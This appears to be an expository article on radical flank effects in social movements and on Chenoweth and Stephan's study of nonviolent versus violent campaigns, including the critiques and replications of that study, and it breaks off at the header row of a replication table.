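# Radical flank effects and the record of violent and nonviolent movements

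## What a radical flank is and how its effects are measured

A radical flank is the part of a social movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the movement's other groups. The other groups, which use accepted tactics and ask for more limited changes, are the moderates. A radical flank effect is the change that the flank causes in the moderates' support, funds or success. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. Scholars have studied these effects in movements including American feminism, the struggle against apartheid in South Africa and British climate protest, and have reported gains in some cases and losses in others.

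On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Peaceful groups that campaign against the rapid development of AI quickly disowned the attack. In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN report, Duffy (2026) quoted two people with opposite expectations about whether it would help or hurt those groups. Doug McAdam, a Stanford University sociologist, said that radical outbursts can lend credibility to a movement's moderates, and that this movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. Maxime Fournes, head of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, worried that such attacks would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad.

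Each of them could cite research. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what researchers called radical and what they counted as a gain.

### What makes a flank radical

Protest tactics form a rough scale of severity. The mildest is lawful protest, such as a petition or a march. Next is nonviolent disruption, such as a road blockade, which causes an obstruction or breaks the law but injures nobody and destroys nothing. Property damage follows, then unarmed violence, such as rioting or stone-throwing by people who are not an organised armed force, and finally killing. Parts of this order are debatable. For example, a smashed window in an empty office may be either more or less alarming than a scuffle at a demonstration.

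A group can also be radical in what it wants. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, sorted existing definitions and found that scholars separate radicals from moderates by their methods, by the extent of the change they seek, and by their rhetoric and readiness to compromise. A group can be radical in one of these respects and moderate in another. It may seek to abolish all animal farming only by handing out leaflets, or wreck delivery trucks just to get larger cages. In 1975, Jo Freeman described a radical flank of the American women's movement that included lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals went beyond those of the mainstream. She judged that they had strengthened the bargaining position of the National Organization for Women. McCammon, Bergner and Arch, in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015),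 found a positive effect in another case without violence. Conflict among women's groups in Texas helped the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment because moderates could publicly distance themselves from the radicals and so get politicians to listen to them.

The label depends on the audience as well. The sociologist Herbert Haines popularised the idea of a radical flank through his work on the American civil rights movement. His *Radical Flank Effects* ties the label to the legitimacy that outsiders grant to a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics, so a group can become moderate without changing anything it does. For example, people who block roads are radicals beside a charity that collects signatures, but if saboteurs start to attack pipelines, the road-blockers may seem moderate enough for ministers to meet.

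Researchers define radical flanks differently, so their results may not be comparable. Chenoweth and Schock counted a violent flank inside a campaign only if it had killed at least one person on the opposing side. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, told participants about a climate group that damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Findings about such a group are weak evidence about the effects of killing. Simpson and colleagues also varied the group's tactics and demands separately and found that extreme tactics changed opinion of the moderates, while extreme demands hardly did.

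### How a flank could help the moderates

The best-studied way a radical flank can increase support for moderates is contrast. When people learn that one group has destroyed property, they judge the next group they hear about against it. Moderates then seem less extreme, even though they have not changed, so people identify with them more easily and support them more.

A radical flank can also bring attention. News of an attack or a blockade reaches people who had never thought about the cause, and reporters who cover the radicals call the moderates for comment, as Duffy did with PauseAI. It is uncertain how much this attention helps the movement, since the same coverage includes the worst news about it.

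Pressure on opponents does not require public sympathy. When radicals cause disruption, damage or fear, a government or company wants it to stop but does not want to reward them, so it settles with the moderates. Grandy and Hiatt accordingly define a positive effect as one in which the movement's targets come to see the moderates as more reasonable. Chenoweth and Schock give the example of American labour, where collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist unions had mobilised in the early twentieth century. However, a deal with the moderates ends the pressure only if the radicals' followers then stop, and an opponent who doubts that they will has less reason to concede anything.

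Some scholars add protection to the list, arguing that armed self-defence has shielded unarmed activists from attack by the state or hostile neighbours. That claim is more about survival than persuasion, and it is hardly relevant to movements whose members face no such attacks.

### How a flank could hurt them

In guilt by association, the observer draws the opposite conclusion from the same news, blaming the whole movement for the attack and thinking worse of everyone in it. Psychologists call this assimilation. A movement's opponents have an interest in encouraging it. After the attack on Altman's home, The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* quoted Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, who blamed the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd". That phrase includes Stop AI, a protest group that says its moderators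 had told the suspect he would be banned from its forum if he talked about violence.

Whether contrast or assimilation is stronger probably depends on whether people see moderates and radicals as two groups or one. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they openly disown the radicals. They expect the gain to shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the factions are the same. Their experiments did not test either expectation.

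Violence can also reduce participation in a movement. When an armed group is active, all resistance becomes more dangerous, even holding a placard in a square. People who have children or could lose their jobs stay home, which weakens a campaign that relies on large numbers.

An attack also gives the authorities an excuse to repress the whole movement, including people who had nothing to do with it. Unarmed protesters otherwise have some protection, because public outrage may rebound on the government when police beat peaceful demonstrators. Scholars of civil resistance, which is organised struggle by unarmed people through strikes, boycotts, sit-ins and other noncooperation, call this backfire. The outrage is likely to be weaker if the demonstrators have gunmen beside them. Chenoweth and Schock note that states may even use agents provocateurs to start violence, which suggests that some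 governments expect to benefit from it. Organisation may matter too. *Waves of Contention*, a study of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, links state repression to radicals who lack formal organisation.

Several of these processes can operate at once. An armed group might protect demonstrators from the police but also frighten away half of the people who would have joined the demonstration. When a study finds no overall effect, the radical flank may have had no effect, or two large effects may have cancelled out.

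### What counts as a gain

Studies of radical flanks measure at least six outcomes: opinion of the radicals, opinion of the moderates, support for the policy both want, donations, votes, and the policy itself. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) gives this variety as one reason the findings conflict.

The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A factory discharges waste into a river beside a town of 10,000 adults. The River Society collects signatures for a ban. A smaller group, Shut It Down, wants the same ban and blocks the town's only bridge for a morning. A pollster questions every adult the week before the blockade and again the week after.

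| Share of adults who support | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shut It Down | 30% | 18% |
| The River Society | 50% | 56% |
| A ban on the discharge | 55% | 55% |

Shut It Down has lost 1,200 supporters, many of whom were stuck in the traffic, while 600 people who used to find the River Society a little shrill now consider it quite sensible by comparison. Nobody has changed their mind about the river. A critic can truthfully report that the blockade lost the activists two-fifths of their supporters, and a sympathiser that it won new friends for the movement's largest group. Suppose also that donations to the River Society double, and that the mayor, who favoured the ban, narrowly loses the next election to a candidate who promises to keep the bridge open. The factory is still discharging waste, but the blockade now counts as a success if measured by funds and a failure if measured by votes.

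Chenoweth and Schock also argue that the older literature often confused short-term goals, such as money and attention, with the long-term outcome. Money helps a movement, but an increase in funding does not by itself show that the movement achieved a long-term outcome such as a new law.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If movements with violent flanks lose more often than movements without them, the violence may have caused the defeats, or earlier defeats may have led to the violence. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) concludes that repeated, undeniable failure makes protesters both withdraw and become more willing to use radical methods. If so, violence would be more common in losing movements even where it did not contribute to their defeat.

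Differences in size can bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making violence look more effective than it is. A movement of two million people is more likely than a movement of two thousand to include someone who turns violent, and it is also more likely to win, so violence will be correlated with victory even where it contributed nothing. Simpson and colleagues add that radicals may escalate in a last effort to be noticed because the moderates are already gaining ground, in which case data from a single point in time will make the escalation look like the cause of the moderates' success.

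Conditions outside the movement can also create a misleading correlation between violence and concessions. *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (Villagrán, 2025) used survey data from Chile between 2016 and 2019, a period that ended in mass unrest, and found that falling trust in politics increased tolerance of violence by protesters. If low trust also weakens a government's hold on power, riots and concessions will occur together even if the riots didn't cause the concessions.

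In all these selection effects, a tactic falsely appears to work or fail because the movements that adopt it already had different chances of success. The effects bias estimates in different directions, so a reader cannot correct for them by lowering every estimate. The choice of cases adds another bias. Most studies that report a positive effect examine a single movement, often an American one, and scholars tend to write about movements in which something interesting happened. William Gamson's comparison of 53 American challenging groups, an early attempt to avoid this bias, found no sign that militant organisations improved the chances of less militant ones.

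Measuring a radical flank's effect is difficult because researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the flank (the counterfactual), which they can't observe. For example, they can't observe how the AI protest movement of April 2026 would have developed if nobody had attacked Altman's home. They need a stand-in for the counterfactual, and their methods differ mainly in where they look for one.

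### Four research designs

Cross-national regression compares campaigns in different countries. Chenoweth and Schock took 106 mainly unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and recorded whether an armed group was active at the same time, whether the campaign won, and features such as the country's population and level of democracy. The regression estimates how the chance of success differs between campaigns with and without an armed group when the recorded features are equal. It cannot adjust for features nobody recorded, such as the leaders' skill. Adjusting for more features can also mislead. If violence scares participants away, comparing only campaigns of the same size will hide that harm. Chenoweth and Schock found that campaigns with violent flanks drew about half as many participants, but they warned that the causation might run the other way, and they called their regression results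 only suggestive.

A natural experiment relies on an accident that the movement does not control. If rain thins out the marches in some towns but not others, and does not affect the vote in any other way, the rained-out towns show roughly what would have happened with less protest. Where there is no such accident, researchers can compare changes over time. To study the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, Lo Faso (2026), in *Where Do Protests Win or Lose Votes?*, followed American neighbourhoods through the presidential elections from 2012 to 2024. He used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in less exposed neighbourhoods from the change in more exposed ones. This method is sound only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the protests, and Lo Faso found no divergence between them beforehand. Neighbourhoods near protest sites shifted towards the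 Republican candidate, and those where participants lived shifted towards the Democrat. He could not distinguish the net effect from zero, so a national total would have hidden both shifts.

A before-and-after survey compares each person's answers after a protest with their answers before it. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, questioned the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week of November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Other events in the same week can also change people's answers. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, was taking place at the time, and Social Change Lab attributed a rise in support for climate policy mostly to the summit. It therefore checked whether the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental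 organisation, and found that they had. This suggests that the protest increased support for Friends of the Earth but doesn't prove it, because people who followed the climate news more closely than usual that week would also have heard about much besides the protest.

Only randomised experiments remove selection effects by design. Researchers randomly assign participants to read about a moderate group alongside either a radical group or another moderate one. With enough participants, the two sets of readers will be alike in everything else. These experiments are artificial, though, because the groups are usually invented, the reading takes minutes, and the result is an opinion on a questionnaire. Simpson and colleagues concede that presenting the two groups in quick succession probably favours contrast over guilt by association. The field's strongest causal evidence therefore concerns short-term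 opinion, while its evidence about laws and governments rests on comparisons that are much easier to dispute.

### Whether violence works and whether it is permissible

In 2017 two American activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, admitted that they had sabotaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and wrecked machinery. Dasch and colleagues quote Montoya's defence that even people who disliked the tactics could "clearly see their necessity". "Necessity" here combines a strategic claim, that the sabotage would achieve something lawful means could not, with a moral claim that this would make it right.

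Social science can test the strategic claim but cannot establish the moral one. Even if a perfect experiment showed that firebombing an executive's house raised support for AI regulation by ten points, the people asleep inside would have the same right not to be burned. Most moral views allow some harm for the sake of some results, as in war or self-defence, but under those views the justification also depends on things an opinion poll can't establish: who suffers the harm, whether that person is liable to be harmed, and whether something milder would have worked.

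Evidence that violence fails has more moral force than evidence that it succeeds. Anyone who justifies violence by its results loses that justification if it does not produce them. Even inconclusive evidence weakens such a case, because the injury is almost certain and the benefit is a guess. Evidence about political results does not refute defences of violence on other grounds, such as retribution or the immediate protection of a life. Strict pacifists do not need the evidence, because they reject violence whatever its results.

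## Campaigns to overthrow governments: Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison

People who argue that violence harms a movement often cite the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of these campaigns had maximalist goals, meaning that they aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or separate a territory from a state. Campaigns that relied mainly on civil resistance succeeded about twice as often as those that relied on arms. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) describes the study as the main point of reference for research on whether nonviolence works.

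Chenoweth and Stephan compare whole campaigns, either unarmed uprisings or armed insurgencies, and do not separate a movement's moderates from its radicals. Their comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about radical flanks. Still, several of the reasons they give for the failure of armed campaigns would also apply to a peaceful movement with a violent fringe.

### How the study arose

Chenoweth had expected the opposite result. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*, a 2019 interview, Chenoweth had studied terrorism and civil war and suspected that only violent force had achieved major political change. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* reports that in 2006 Chenoweth attended a four-day workshop run by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, an organisation in Washington. The participants read about peaceful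 victories in Serbia, Poland and the Philippines, but Chenoweth kept thinking of defeats such as Hungary in 1956, Tiananmen Square, and Burma in 1988, and wondered whether the victories were outliers.

Stephan, who was also at the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a test that would satisfy a sceptic. They drafted a rough proposal within a day and spent about two years collecting data. Chenoweth had started out expecting to refute the case for nonviolent resistance. Stephan had a professional interest in the result, since by 2008 she was the center's director of educational initiatives.

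Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) published the first results in a journal article, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Their book of the same title (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011) developed the theory and added more tests. Both use the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset.

### What counted as a campaign

In NAVCO, a campaign is a series of observable, continuing actions in pursuit of a political goal. It may last days or years, but it must have recognisable leaders, which excludes spontaneous riots. Harvard Magazine also reports a minimum of 1,000 participants. The goal had to be ending a regime, ending an occupation, or secession, but Stephan and Chenoweth made exceptions for about ten campaigns, four nonviolent and six violent. They left out major social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement.

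Chenoweth and Stephan defend this restriction in the book's first chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, arguing that it makes the test harder. Scholars usually associate the overthrow of governments with violence and civil rights with peaceful protest, so it would be more surprising if nonviolence did better in uprisings. The restriction also makes the result less informative for anyone who wants a new regulation from a government that will stay in office.

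The researchers compiled the nonviolent and violent halves of their list differently. For nonviolent campaigns, they searched the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements, checked the results against encyclopedias and a large bibliography, and asked experts in the field which campaigns they had missed. For violent campaigns, they relied mainly on existing lists of wars and insurgencies. The most important of these, the Correlates of War, includes only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths.

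Chenoweth and Stephan classified campaigns by their main method. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it was primarily or entirely so, and as violent if it had committed a significant amount of violence. Violence by the government did not count. They concede that the labels simplify messy histories, such as that of South Africa's African National Congress, which used both methods at different times. Because a "primarily" nonviolent campaign could include some violence, a high success rate for the nonviolent group is not evidence that its campaigns were free of rioters or gunmen.

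Both methods of compiling the list miss movements that failed early. If a government arrests forty would-be guerrillas in their first month, there is no war to record. Historians may also have nothing to write about if a government breaks up a protest movement at its second meeting. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge the problem and reply that it affects both violent and nonviolent campaigns, but this is an adequate answer only if it affects them about equally.

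### What counted as success

Chenoweth and Stephan count a campaign as a full success only if it achieved its stated goal and had a discernible effect on that outcome. The Nazis left Greece, as the Greek resistance wanted, but the campaign was not a full success by this definition because the Allied victory was the main reason they left.

For a campaign to count as a success, the article required its goal to come about within two years of the campaign's end, while the book required this within one year of the campaign's peak. A movement that peaked in 1985, disbanded in 1986 and achieved its goal in 1987 would be a success under the article's rule but not under the book's. The book's stricter rule has odd results for long struggles. Harvard Magazine reports that India's independence movement, the model for much of the civil resistance that followed, counts as only a partial success because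 the British took too long to leave.

Partial success, which the article calls "limited success", means significant concessions short of the goal, such as local autonomy for a region that wanted independence, or a new dictator in place of the old one. Everything else counts as failure, including campaigns still under way in 2006, such as the West Papuan campaign against Indonesia, which began in 1964. Counting ongoing campaigns as failures lowers the measured success rate of whichever method tends to produce longer conflicts, which is probably armed insurgency.

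Harvard Magazine also lists the absence of foreign material aid as a condition of success. That can't describe the 2008 analysis, in which Stephan and Chenoweth estimated how much aid from foreign states improved a campaign's chances.

### The headline numbers

In the 2008 article, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Researchers express this gap in two ways that are easy to confuse.

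| Main method | Full success | Anything less | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 53% | 47% | 53 ÷ 47 = 1.13 |
| Violent | 26% | 74% | 26 ÷ 74 = 0.35 |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded at about 2.0 times the rate of violent ones, which is what "twice as likely to succeed" means. The odds ratio for the same comparison is about 3.2. Reading this as "three times as likely" exaggerates the difference.

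The odds ratio matters because logistic regression, the usual method for outcomes that either happen or don't, works with the natural logarithm of the odds. A regression on these percentages with no other variables would give nonviolence a coefficient of about 1.17, the logarithm of 3.2. A coefficient of 1.1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.0, and one of 1.3 to an odds ratio of 3.7. For a campaign with a 26% chance of success using violence, those coefficients imply a 51% or 56% chance without it. So if a model adjusts for other differences between campaigns and still gives a coefficient between 1.1 and 1.3, the adjustment has changed the raw gap very little.

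Chenoweth and Stephan say in the book that the advantage remained after they adjusted for the regime's type, capabilities and use of repression. They issued corrected tables in April 2026. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute that the advantage remains after modest changes to the models.

Among 234 campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth describe the nonviolent ones as more than six times likelier to achieve full success. Their figure, 6.39, compares the ratio of successes to failures in the two groups, not the chances of success. If violent campaigns under repression won once for every two defeats, multiplying that ratio by 6.39 would give nonviolent campaigns about 3.2 wins per defeat. Leaving partial successes aside, the chance of winning would be 33% for violent campaigns and 76% for nonviolent ones, a large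 difference but only a little more than double.

The gap also depends on the goal. Civil resistance had a large advantage in campaigns against a country's own regime, but only a slight one in campaigns over territory, such as those against occupation. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, while 4 of 41 violent ones did. Chenoweth and Stephan reasonably conclude that secession nearly always fails whatever the method. Among the few campaigns with other goals, such as the struggle against apartheid, only nonviolent ones succeeded.

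Even among nonviolent campaigns, about one in four failed outright, and roughly another fifth achieved only some of their goals.

### Why unarmed campaigns might win more often

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation begins with a person deciding whether to join. They argue that the moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers to joining are all lower for civil resistance than for armed struggle. A guerrilla band needs recruits who are fit, willing to kill, able to find it in hiding and prepared to leave home for months. A boycott requires much less, and so does banging a pot at the kitchen window for ten minutes, as protesters in Latin America have done.

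Lower barriers to participation should bring in more people and more kinds of people. In East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, the armed resistance never had more than 1,500 active fighters, while the later unarmed campaign formed alliances with tens of thousands of participants. A large movement can survive the arrest of its leaders, and a varied one can put pressure on a government in more places, because dockers, bank clerks and civil servants each do work that the government needs and can stop doing it.

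A broad crowd is also more likely to have ties to the people who keep the government in power. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators demanding the resignation of Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. According to Chenoweth, some officers later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Officers facing armed insurgents have less reason to hesitate, since the insurgents may kill them whether or not they defect. Officials may also find it easier to bargain with opponents who haven't been killing their colleagues.

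The remaining step is backfire, which can anger the public, divide the government's supporters and alienate its foreign allies. It tends to be weaker when the government faces armed rebels. Part of the reason, according to Stephan and Chenoweth, is that people infer a group's aims from its methods, so they tend to assume that a violent group wants something extreme even if its demands are modest.

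The statistics in the 2008 article support some of these steps better than others. Defections by the security forces were strongly associated with victory for nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth had predicted that nonviolent campaigns would be more likely than violent ones to produce such defections, but the difference was not statistically significant. Defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the other nonviolent victories, bureaucrats and civilians may have switched sides instead, as they did in many of the European revolutions of 1989, but their data did not measure this.

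The evidence for backfire is weaker. Nonviolent campaigns did better than violent ones under repression, but repression did not measurably help them, so their advantage could mean only that they suffered less from it. The article did not measure participation. Stephan and Chenoweth listed it as a necessary addition, and three years later they made it central to the book's argument.

### The Philippines in 1986

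Chenoweth and Stephan's case studies of the theory include the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, which is useful because he faced armed opponents as well as nonviolent ones. Marcos had declared martial law in 1972. During the late 1970s the New People's Army, the armed wing of the Communist Party of the Philippines, spread to every region of the country but never came close to taking power. Some frustrated members of the mainstream opposition turned to arson and bombing. They won no concessions, and the United States government blacklisted them as terrorists.

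In 1983 Benigno Aquino, the best-known opposition politician, returned from exile, and his military escort killed him at Manila's airport. About 2 million people turned out for his funeral procession. The killing backfired, much as the theory describes, by drawing in groups that the guerrillas had not won over. Leaders of the Catholic Church who had cooperated with Marcos began to denounce him, and business owners in Makati, Manila's financial district, organised weekly demonstrations. In 1984 strikes shut down whole cities.

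Marcos called a snap election for February 1986, expecting to win or rig the vote. The opposition united behind Aquino's widow, Corazon, who insisted that her supporters refrain from violence. A civic group trained 500,000 volunteers to monitor the vote. When Marcos claimed victory anyway, Corazon Aquino held a rally of 2 million people and announced a campaign of civil disobedience. The day after Marcos's inauguration, Filipinos went on general strike, boycotted the state media and withdrew their money from banks controlled by his associates.

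The soldiers' defection began with disaffected officers, led by Juan Ponce Enrile, who had been planning an armed attack on the presidential palace. When the government discovered the plot, the officers barricaded themselves in two military camps outside Manila, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. The archbishop of Manila called on the public to protect them. Hundreds of thousands of civilians, including nuns and priests, stood between the camps and Marcos's tanks, and the tanks withdrew. Soldiers across the country then mutinied. The American government made clear that it would no longer fund Marcos, and on February 25 Aquino took the oath of office. That evening American helicopters carried Marcos out of the capital on his way to Hawaii.

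Stephan and Chenoweth argue that the movement's breadth made defection legitimate. This is a convincing explanation for the soldiers who mutinied after the standoff, but not for the first rebels, who were already plotting a coup. The crowds helped those rebels by stopping loyal troops from crushing them. It is hard to tell from one case whether the crowds would have won without the mutiny.

The contrast with the communists does not isolate the effect of violence either. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the party's marginalisation to its reliance on armed struggle, but also to its rigid ideology, its insistence on party rule and its boycott of elections. Marcos was also a weaker opponent by 1986, because he was seriously ill and the economy had been in trouble since a financial crisis in 1979.

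Burma shows that large protests may not be enough to bring down a government. In August 1988 the army killed more than 1,000 demonstrators in three days, yet afterwards more than a million people marched in Rangoon and other cities, and local strike committees began to run some of the towns. Several hundred air force troops changed sides, but the army as a whole did not. While opposition leaders argued over who would head the new government, the military staged another coup and ended the protests by shooting and arresting people. Stephan and Chenoweth chose the case because it did not fit their pattern. They blame the failure on divisions within the opposition and its dependence on a few leading figures, above all Aung San Suu Kyi, whom the generals could put under house arrest.

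### Democracy and civil war afterwards

Chenoweth and Stephan also compared what happened to countries after the campaigns ended. Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that countries with nonviolent campaigns were about ten times more likely to become democracies within five years than countries with violent ones, whether or not the campaign succeeded. In their book, they add that the democracies that follow successful civil resistance last longer and are less likely to relapse into civil war.

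Chenoweth argues that failed campaigns bring a benefit because they strengthen reformers within the ruling elite and give activists experience. The two examples in the interview are Egypt, where veterans of the unsuccessful Kefaya movement of the early 2000s helped to organise the 2011 uprising, and Myanmar, where the army crushed protests in 2007 but had introduced reforms by 2012. Both examples look worse now, because Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013 and Myanmar's took back full power in 2021. Researchers using a five-year window can record a democratic opening but miss its later reversal.

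Selection effects are a serious worry here, because unions, churches and a partly free press make it easier both to organise a general strike and to build a democracy. Some of the tenfold difference may therefore reflect the countries rather than the campaigns. It is easier to believe that armed campaigns raise the risk of later civil war, since an armed victory leaves behind commanders, weapons and people with recent experience of using them. Even so, selection may matter here too, because civil wars tend to break out in places that were already prone to them.

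### The 3.5% rule

In a 2013 TEDx talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the country's population had taken part in a single peak event. This is the best-known number associated with the research, but it does not appear in the book. The claim built on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach.

The 3.5% threshold counts only the people observed at one event, usually the largest demonstration, or the maximum number of fighters in an armed campaign, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. It does not include sympathisers who stayed at home or add up everyone who took part over the months. The Philippines had roughly 55 million people in 1986, so a rally of 2 million was about 3.6% of the population, just above the threshold. Robson's article for BBC Future also lists Estonia's Singing Revolution in the late 1980s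 and Georgia's Rose Revolution in 2003 as campaigns that reached it. In the United States today, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people.

The data could not show that the 3.5% rule guaranteed success, though early accounts presented it as close to a law. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, wrote that movements which reached the threshold had never failed, and Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that this share of the population "guarantees a successful campaign". Even if twenty campaigns had crossed the threshold and all of them had won, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate twenty wins in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

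The 3.5% rule turned out to have exceptions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that the 2011–2014 uprising in Bahrain failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain's government had help from Saudi troops, who were presumably less likely than local police to recognise relatives in the crowd. Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei as an exception. Chenoweth now calls the figure a rule of thumb, and a tendency rather than a law.

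Movements also don't need to reach the 3.5% threshold to succeed. Chenoweth notes that most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached it, so having only 1% of the population on the streets doesn't mean a movement will fail.

It is also unclear how much the size of the crowd itself contributes to a movement's success. A movement that can bring 3.5% of a country to one demonstration usually already has organisers, money, strategy and wide public sympathy, any of which might explain its victory. Chenoweth accepts this, listing organisation, momentum and strategic leadership as probably just as important as size and often necessary to achieve it. People may also join late, when the government already looks finished, in which case the crowd is a result of the movement's success. Chenoweth also cautions that the rule may not apply to movements seeking reform. The campaigns behind the original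 figure all took place before the rule was known, so nobody knows whether it would hold for a movement that set out to reach 3.5% without the years of organising that earlier movements needed to get there.

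## The dispute over whether the comparison holds

Unarmed movements may succeed more often for reasons that have little to do with being unarmed, so the doubt about whether large crowds cause victory extends to Chenoweth and Stephan's whole comparison. Critics have also argued that the list of campaigns is incomplete, that its labels fit many campaigns badly, and that the book's regressions are weaker than they look. The two replications of those regressions, published in 2023 and 2026, cast doubt on the advantage of nonviolence, but neither concludes that violence works better.

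### Campaigns missing from the list

Failed nonviolent campaigns are more likely to be missing from NAVCO than failed violent ones, because an insurgency that killed thousands is hard to overlook. Dworschak calls this a streetlight effect, after the story of a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. If NAVCO misses mainly nonviolent failures, its success rate for nonviolent campaigns is too high.

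The sources for the nonviolent half of the list give some reason for suspicion. One was a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, a subject that over-represents successful movements. Another examined a few selected uprisings. The large bibliography covered only English-language material available in British libraries. The lists of wars used for the violent half were more systematic.

Dworschak reports that Fabrice Lehoucq, in *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2015), named 13 South American campaigns that he thought met NAVCO's criteria but were missing from the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the dataset had missed some cases, as first versions commonly do, but that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria. Looser criteria could explain part of the pattern, because they would probably admit smaller campaigns, which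 are more likely to fail.

Adding Lehoucq's eleven cases barely changes the success rate of nonviolent campaigns. The data include roughly 106 such campaigns, of which 53%, or about 56, succeeded. With his cases, the total is 59 successes in 117 campaigns, or 50%. For the nonviolent rate to fall to the 26% for violent campaigns, the list would have to be missing about 109 nonviolent failures and no nonviolent successes, which would make it less than half complete. In a similar check in their book, Chenoweth and Stephan assumed that half of the violent campaigns were really failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still did not succeed more often.

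Dworschak objects that this check uses only raw success rates. Once a regression adjusts for other differences between campaigns, far fewer missing failures can affect the result. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), argued that NAVCO leaves out many successful violent revolutions as well as failed nonviolent ones. Both omissions would make nonviolence look more effective, relative to violence, than it was.

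### Campaigns that are hard to classify

Anisin also objected to the period the data cover. The list begins in 1900, so it excludes the wars of independence in Spanish America, most of which succeeded, and the revolutions of 1848, most of which failed. It is not obvious which way a longer list would move the result.

His other complaint, which Lehoucq shares, is that many campaigns have no single main method. If a million people march and strike while a few thousand burn police stations, NAVCO classifies the campaign as nonviolent. A victory then counts as a success for nonviolence even if the fires helped to frighten the government, and a defeat counts as a failure of nonviolence even if the fires caused it. Labelling campaigns as either violent or nonviolent therefore blurs the comparison without necessarily favouring either side.

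Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) responded to these criticisms in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*. They recognise that a primary method is difficult to identify, but they value the comparison because it challenged the belief that sufficiently ruthless violence will always defeat unarmed opponents. They are right to reject that belief, but doing so hardly requires statistics, since a few clear cases of unarmed victory over a brutal government are enough to refute it. Their point does not answer the criticism of the two-to-one ratio, which depends on how Chenoweth and Stephan sorted every mixed campaign.

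Onken and her co-authors also cite the book's conclusion that nonviolent campaigns did as well against repressive governments as against milder ones. But in one of the book's fullest regressions, violent repression was associated with about 83% lower odds of success, although that estimate pools armed and unarmed campaigns.

### Movements that could already win

The most serious objection is that a movement's choice of method may depend on how much support it already has. Imagine a country with two opposition movements. One has the support of the unions, the shopkeepers and half the civil service, so it can call a general strike. The other is a persecuted party with 300 committed members, too few for a strike to have any effect, so it buys rifles. If the first movement wins and the second loses, someone comparing methods will credit the strike, although the first movement might have won with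 rifles too.

Gleditsch, Dahl, Gates and Gonzalez studied this choice in *Accounting for Numbers* (2021). As Dworschak summarises the problem, having many supporters may both raise a movement's chance of success and make nonviolent methods possible. Selection can also work in the other direction. A movement that faces an overwhelming army may choose nonviolence because armed revolt would be suicidal, and the raw comparison would then understate how well nonviolence works. The first pattern seems more common, but nobody has measured the balance between them.

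Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for selection with instrumental variables. An instrument affects which method a movement chooses but has no other connection with whether it wins. Researchers can then treat the part of the choice that the instrument explains as if it were random. The book's instruments included the government's democracy score and its national power. A weak or democratic government may well be easier to beat by any method, so these measures probably affect the outcome directly. Dworschak reproduced the calculation but thinks it breaks this condition, and Crabtree and Holbein likewise call the assumptions implausible and the estimates unstable. The book therefore does not convincingly separate the effect of nonviolence from the prospects of the movements that chose it.

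### Dworschak's replication

Chenoweth and Stephan published their data and code, and Dworschak used them to rerun the book's eight main regressions. He obtained the same coefficients.

| Model | Campaigns | Coefficient for nonviolence (standard error) | Odds ratio | Adjusts for participation? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
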